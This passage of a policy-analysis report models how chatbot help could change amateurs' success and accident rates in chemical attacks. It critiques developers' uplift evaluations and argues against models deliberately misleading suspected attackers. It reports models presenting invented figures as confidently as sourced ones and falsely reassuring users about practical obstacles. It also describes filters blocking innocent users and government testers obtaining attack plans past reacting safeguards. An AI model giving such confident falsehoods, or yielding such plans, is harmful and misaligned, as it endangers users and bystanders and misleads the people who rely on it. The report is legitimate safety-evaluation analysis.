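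The number of newcomers may depend on how easy an attack looks. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) predicts which attacks will appeal to terrorists from the expected gain, calculated by multiplying together the chances of passing each stage and the gain if the operation succeeds. But amateurs do not know their real chances. If a chatbot makes the first two stages look easy and does not mention the third, people may overestimate S and try something that cannot work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably try as success became more likely, but their method does not include this effect.

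Attacks need not increase in proportion to the number of people able to carry them out. Righetti estimated the effect of a future AI system that helps with both laboratory work and planning. It would increase the number of people able to engineer a dangerous virus 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but would raise the annual chance of a resulting epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. Most of the newly capable people would have less training than biologists with doctorates, and he assumes that they would be much less likely to try.

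A surge in attempts could also reduce d. *Terror Queues* models undercover agents who are either looking for new plots or dealing with those they have already found. If AI led many people with no chance of success to plot attacks, agents dealing with them would have less time to find the few who might succeed.

### Independent stages

The examples give everyone the same chance of passing each stage, but a person who passes one stage is probably more capable than average and so more likely to pass the next. Righetti warns that ignoring this makes the estimated chance of success too low.

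Suppose half the people have a 35% chance of passing each stage and half have a 5% chance, so the average is still 20%. The average chance of success per attempt then rises from 0.8% to 2.2%. The chance of an accident rises only from 6.2% to 6.3%, because most accidents happen at the first stage, which everyone reaches. Differences in skill therefore affect the danger to intended victims much more than the total number of accidents.

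Another simplification is that each stage offers only one way through. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that treating interchangeable routes as a single route understates the chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance of passing by at least one of them is:

p = 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

If a person can try two routes through a stage, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance of passing is 36% when accidents are ignored. Accidents lower it to 35%, because someone hurt on the first route does not try the second. The chance of an accident at that stage rises from 5% with one route to nearly 9% with two. A last stage is impossible only if every route through it is closed.

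The number of stages also matters. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson model biological risk with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. If an event occurs, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls. In this example, removing one of the three stages altogether raises S from 0.8% to 4%, while H falls slightly, to 6%. This is the worst kind of help for the intended victims, because the attacker skips the hazards of a stage as well as its difficulty.

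### Learning from failure

The repetition formula also assumes that people learn nothing from a failed attempt. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, tested this assumption on grant applicants, entrepreneurs and 3,178 terrorist organisations. They counted a terrorist attack as a success if it killed at least one person. In a run of failed attacks, the last tended to wound more people than the first, which should not happen if success were only a matter of luck.

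But many organisations did not improve. The number that never succeeded was of the same order of magnitude as the number that eventually did. Both groups performed about equally well at first and had similar runs of failures, but the organisations that later succeeded were already doing better on their second attempt, and the time between their attempts shortened.

This evidence concerns organisations that had already carried out attacks, mostly with guns and bombs, so it may not apply to one person working with chemicals. But if learning occurs, it can matter as much as AI help. Suppose that after each harmless failure, the baseline chance of passing every stage rises by five percentage points, up to a limit of 60%. Then, even without AI, the chance of eventual success for someone who never gives up rises from 11% to about 49%.

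Learning therefore makes it harder to judge what would have happened without AI. A very persistent person might have acquired much of the skill anyway, so AI would mainly save them time. For someone who would give up after two or three failures, saving time could determine whether they ever succeed.

### Accidents of different severity

In the model so far, every accident injures the same number of bystanders and ends the attempt for good. Both assumptions probably understate the danger to others.

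As an attempt advances, the material may become more harmful, and an accident may injure more people. Suppose an accident injures nobody else at the first stage, one other person at the second and five at the third. Then 1,000 attempts injure 20 bystanders at baseline and 120 with help on the first two stages. Accidents increase by only 58%, but injuries to bystanders increase sixfold because far more of the accidents happen late. This result doesn't depend on the chance of passing the last stage, so it holds even if no attack can succeed.

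A mild injury might not stop someone either. If half of all accidents leave the person able and willing to try again, a persistent attacker's chance of eventual success with the riskier help rises from 22% to 36%. Accidents among drug makers ranged from headaches to deaths, so it would be wrong to count every accident as the end of an attempt.

### Which numbers the evidence can supply

None of the published models above has a separate term for accidents during failed attempts. Righetti lists avoiding self-infection among the skills an attacker would need, but counts self-infection only as a failure to attack.

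The evidence mainly concerns the relative change in p, though the bench trials were in biology and used older models. The invented threefold increase at two stages is much larger than the 1.4-fold estimate from the main laboratory trial. The absolute level of p for amateurs working with real hazards is unknown.

For B, a few attacks account for most of the casualties in the databases, so an average would be a poor guide to the next attack. For b, the drug laboratory records suggest only that several people may be exposed for each maker who is badly hurt. Estimates of d come mostly from plots with other weapons, and no source gives a reliable number of attempts, with or without AI.

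The largest gap in the evidence is the value of a, and especially how AI changes it, because neither the trials nor the drug laboratory records give an accident rate per attempt. Yet in the main example, raising a from 5% to 15% at two stages turned a rise in accidents of about 60% into a fourfold one. Expert judgement would be hard to check here. Murray and colleagues once gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. He had many recorded attacks to draw on. An expert asked how often amateurs injure themselves while following a chatbot's advice on toxic chemicals would have almost nothing to compare a false number with.

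## What uplift evaluations should measure

AI companies are well placed to measure how AI help changes an amateur's chance of having an accident, because they already test whether their models would help someone make a chemical weapon. But they use those tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model, so they measure how far an attacker could get with its help and pay little attention to who might get hurt during the attempt.

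### What the thresholds cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability, called thresholds, and the precautions that follow when a model reaches one. The framework for the Claude models is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a company's report on a model's tests), Anthropic describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

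- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The lower threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), called "High", is much like CB-1. A model reaches it if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The test in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is whether a model would help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

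The measured uplift depends on the baseline. If every rival chatbot offered the same help, a model could still count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, though it might add nothing to what is publicly available today.

All three frameworks are about disasters far larger than an amateur poisoning a relative or accidentally injuring the people next door. Chemical weapons also get less attention than biological ones. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic, reasoning that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to notice. That makes sense for ranking catastrophes, but each smaller attack still injures people, and the authorities may miss their chances, as they did when Aum attacked the Tokyo subway nine months after killing eight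 people in Matsumoto.

Anthropic also revised the higher threshold, CB-2, in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic said the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The following month, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold but could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances. So a model can give a great deal of incomplete uplift and stay below CB-2. Anthropic still responded to that risk by restricting advanced biology in the public version of the model.

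### Little of the evidence is chemical

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either.

The CB-1 label is a precaution, because Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether any model passes that threshold. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves less reason to find out what amateurs could do with the strongest models. In February, Anthropic wrote that it reserved its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it still had to decide what level of protection they needed.

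The combined label "chemical and biological" hides how little of the testing involves chemistry. All the automated weapons-related tests in the Mythos 5.1 card are about biology. OpenAI's evidence was also mainly about biology in July 2025, when the company first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in this category.

For chemistry, Anthropic relied on experts who developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two of them found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, which means it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. When experts disagree that much, the result depends heavily on which ones the company asked. An independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also notes how much the CB-2 decision depended on evaluations by people.

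The June card for Mythos 5 describes a chemical trial in which seven chemists with PhDs planned with the model's help and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, although practical problems that the model could not solve still held the plans back. The card calls these chemists non-experts, presumably because weapons were not their field, but people with doctorates in chemistry are not amateurs. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad plan could change the result.

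The testers' complaints are more useful than their scores for judging the danger to the user. Mythos 5 presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or invented them, and the only way to tell was to work them out again. Mythos 5.1 reassured users that practical obstacles were not a problem until somebody challenged it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the others carried them forward. Most amateurs would be among the others. (The testers used a version without safeguards, in which Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse.)

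### A plan that is mostly right

Suppose a plan gets nine of ten steps right, but the mistake in the tenth would ruin the attempt. A grader who gives credit for each step would score the plan at 90%, while one who considers only whether it would work would score it at zero.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans step by step. According to Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, against 25% for people with only the internet, but all the participants ran into critical failures.

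If Deloitte had graded only on whether the plans would work, both groups would probably have scored zero and the model would have looked harmless. But the 63% score is not the chance that a plan would succeed, which may have been close to zero. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times the control group's score, and the result was 2.53 times. If the reported margin of error is right, the ratio could have been from 2 to 3, so the trial could not show whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway.

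Neither method shows whether people notice and fix the flaw when something goes wrong, or carry on regardless. In June, biology testers found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. In September, Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when challenged, but a revised plan can still be wrong. Both findings come from testers who had already noticed an error.

Graders also need to record the likely consequences of a plan's flaws. Anthropic's experts rate feasibility from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a credible plan from start to finish. This scale measures the size and number of the gaps but not their consequences. Two plans could both score 1 even if one would give the attacker a useless product and the other would poison the attacker and the neighbors. The separate uplift scale doesn't record injury either.

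People who get the help can also misjudge how useful it was. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a scientific problem. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but he asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

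### What outside testers count as help

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and rated about 32% of their responses usable. That rating does not show that anyone could carry out the instructions, and we can't convert the percentage into a chance of success without knowing how many usable answers a person needs. If each answer independently has a 32% chance of being usable, the chance that all of five answers are usable is about 0.3%, while the chance that at least one is usable is about 85%.

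A test of how dangerous models are to their users and the people nearby would also have to count refusals and mistakes separately within the other 68%, because a confident mistake might injure the person who acts on it, while a refusal injures nobody.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also checked whether plans were realistic. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged all four feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The safeguards reacted in every case but did not stop the investigators.

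Two of the plans concerned explosives and two the power grid, and none involved toxic chemicals. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and says the models helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, GAO would need a second team using only a search engine. The investigators were professionals and did not carry out the plans, so the result is weak evidence about what an amateur could do with a toxic chemical.

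### What a better trial could record

The trial most relevant to amateurs would give untrained volunteers a harmless task that requires similar care to hazardous chemistry. Some would have a model and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The task should have several stages, each scored separately.

Few volunteers may reach the later stages, as happened in the eight-week biology trial, so researchers could start some of them at a later stage with the earlier work already done. Those volunteers would be less able on average than people who got there by themselves, so the trial would also need volunteers who start from the beginning.

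To measure accidents, the researchers could replace the toxic material with a harmless dye that shows up under ultraviolet light, then check for it on the volunteer's hands and face, on the door handle, and in the next room. They would separately count dye on the volunteer, which represents self-injury, and dye elsewhere, which represents injury to others.

An evaluation would need about 140 volunteers per group to detect a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of people who have an accident, the increase used in the earlier model. In total, that is nearly twice as many people as took part in the eight-week trial. Counting every unsafe act, rather than only whether each person committed one, would give more information from the same number of people.

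Before each irreversible step, the researchers could also ask volunteers how sure they are that their work so far is correct. They should report the share who were wrong and went ahead. After a failure, volunteers could choose to try again or go home with the same pay. A volunteer's persistence is a poor guide to an attacker's, but it would still matter if people with AI tried again far more often than people without it, because the chance of eventual success depends on the number of attempts.

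An invented example shows what a simple pass rate could miss:

| Out of 100 volunteers | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished the task | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reached the last stage | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Got dye on themselves | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| Spread dye to other people's space | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Went ahead while sure and wrong | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tried again after failing | 30 | 35 | 60 |

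The two models would score the same on a pass-or-fail test. But model B gets three times as many people to the last stage as the internet alone, and nearly four times as many of its users endanger somebody else. It also has more users who are close to succeeding, so a slightly better version might sharply increase the number of successes.

### Is likely self-injury a safety margin?

Developers already treat a model's errors as evidence that it is less dangerous. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 partly because the model makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. The Anthropic risk report notes that Claude Opus 4's advice contained errors that would prevent many attackers from succeeding. Developers could easily start relying on such errors to injure attackers before they can harm anyone else.

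That step has some merit. A forecast that left out accidents would overstate how many attackers reach their victims, and the resulting restrictions would hinder students and working chemists. In the earlier model, if attackers never give up or get arrested, and each accident again injures one other person and each successful attack injures ten, then each attacker injures an average of 4.8 other people with the safer help and 3.0 with the riskier help. The additional accidents therefore do protect people.

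But without AI the average is 2.0, so error-prone help still leaves the public worse off than no help. And if every attacker tries just once, the errors' only effect is to add 160 injured bystanders per 1,000 attempts.

The margin also depends on an accident rate that nobody has measured, and it would shrink as models improved, without anyone deciding to give it up. It creates a bad incentive too, because a company that corrected its model's dangerous safety advice would make the model look riskier.

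Even a reliable safety margin from accidents would be hard to justify. The neighbours never agreed to the risk, and the person who gets hurt may be a teenager who would have lost interest in a month. Developers should include accidents in their harm forecasts and count injured bystanders in the total. They shouldn't treat accidents as a safeguard or use them to justify releasing a model with weaker safeguards.

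### Should a model mislead a suspected attacker?

In a more active version of the same idea, the model could deliberately give a suspected attacker false information. An attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas a believable but useless answer could waste his time and money and give the police longer to find him. Police already use deception in this way. In 2010, undercover FBI agents supplied the fake vehicle bomb that a man tried to set off in Portland.

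A chatbot has no such control over what happens next. It can't see what the person has or who is nearby, so an answer meant to lead nowhere could still cause an accident. It also has only a rough idea of who is asking. Suppose ten out of a million people who ask about hazardous chemicals are attackers, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of those misled would have meant no harm.

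Real filters also flag many innocent people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A student who gets an unnecessary refusal can ask a teacher instead, but one who gets convincing false advice has no reason to ask one.

Users also object to secret interference when nobody's safety is at stake. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic announced it would weaken Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user, in a narrow set of cases. After a furious reaction, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours so that users could see when they had been moved to a weaker model. If people knew that chatbots sometimes lied about poisons, they might stop believing true warnings too, including those that would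 have frightened an attacker into giving up.

Deception is easiest to justify in a police operation with legal authority, where officers know who the suspect is and can step in before anyone gets hurt. That does not justify building deception into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A model can openly refuse to help and still describe the danger accurately.

### Limits on trials and the case for accident reports

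The Los Alamos rule, that no likely mistake by a volunteer should create a hazard, limits what any trial can show. Volunteers who know the dye is harmless may handle it less carefully than they would a poison, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the accident rate. Researchers might also want to plant errors in a model's advice to see who notices. That could be acceptable with harmless materials if volunteers agree beforehand that some advice may be wrong and learn afterwards which parts were.

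Publishing detailed scores for each stage of a realistic attack could show attackers where models help most. Developers could publish only the overall results and the injury counts, and share the rest confidentially with outside reviewers.

No trial can measure how often real accidents happen, so somebody has to record them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none is specifically for chemicals. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, which helps warn other companies but can't be used to estimate how often amateurs fail or get hurt.

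Developers could also publish yearly counts of serious attempts to misuse chemicals, including those that seem to have ended harmlessly. Poison centres and hospitals could ask whether a patient had followed a chatbot's advice and record the answer in its own field, along with who else was affected. They would have to keep those records separate from police files, because someone who fears arrest may not call for help, and a child in the same flat may then go untreated too.

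With the patient's permission, doctors could also look at the conversation itself, which was missing in the bromide case.
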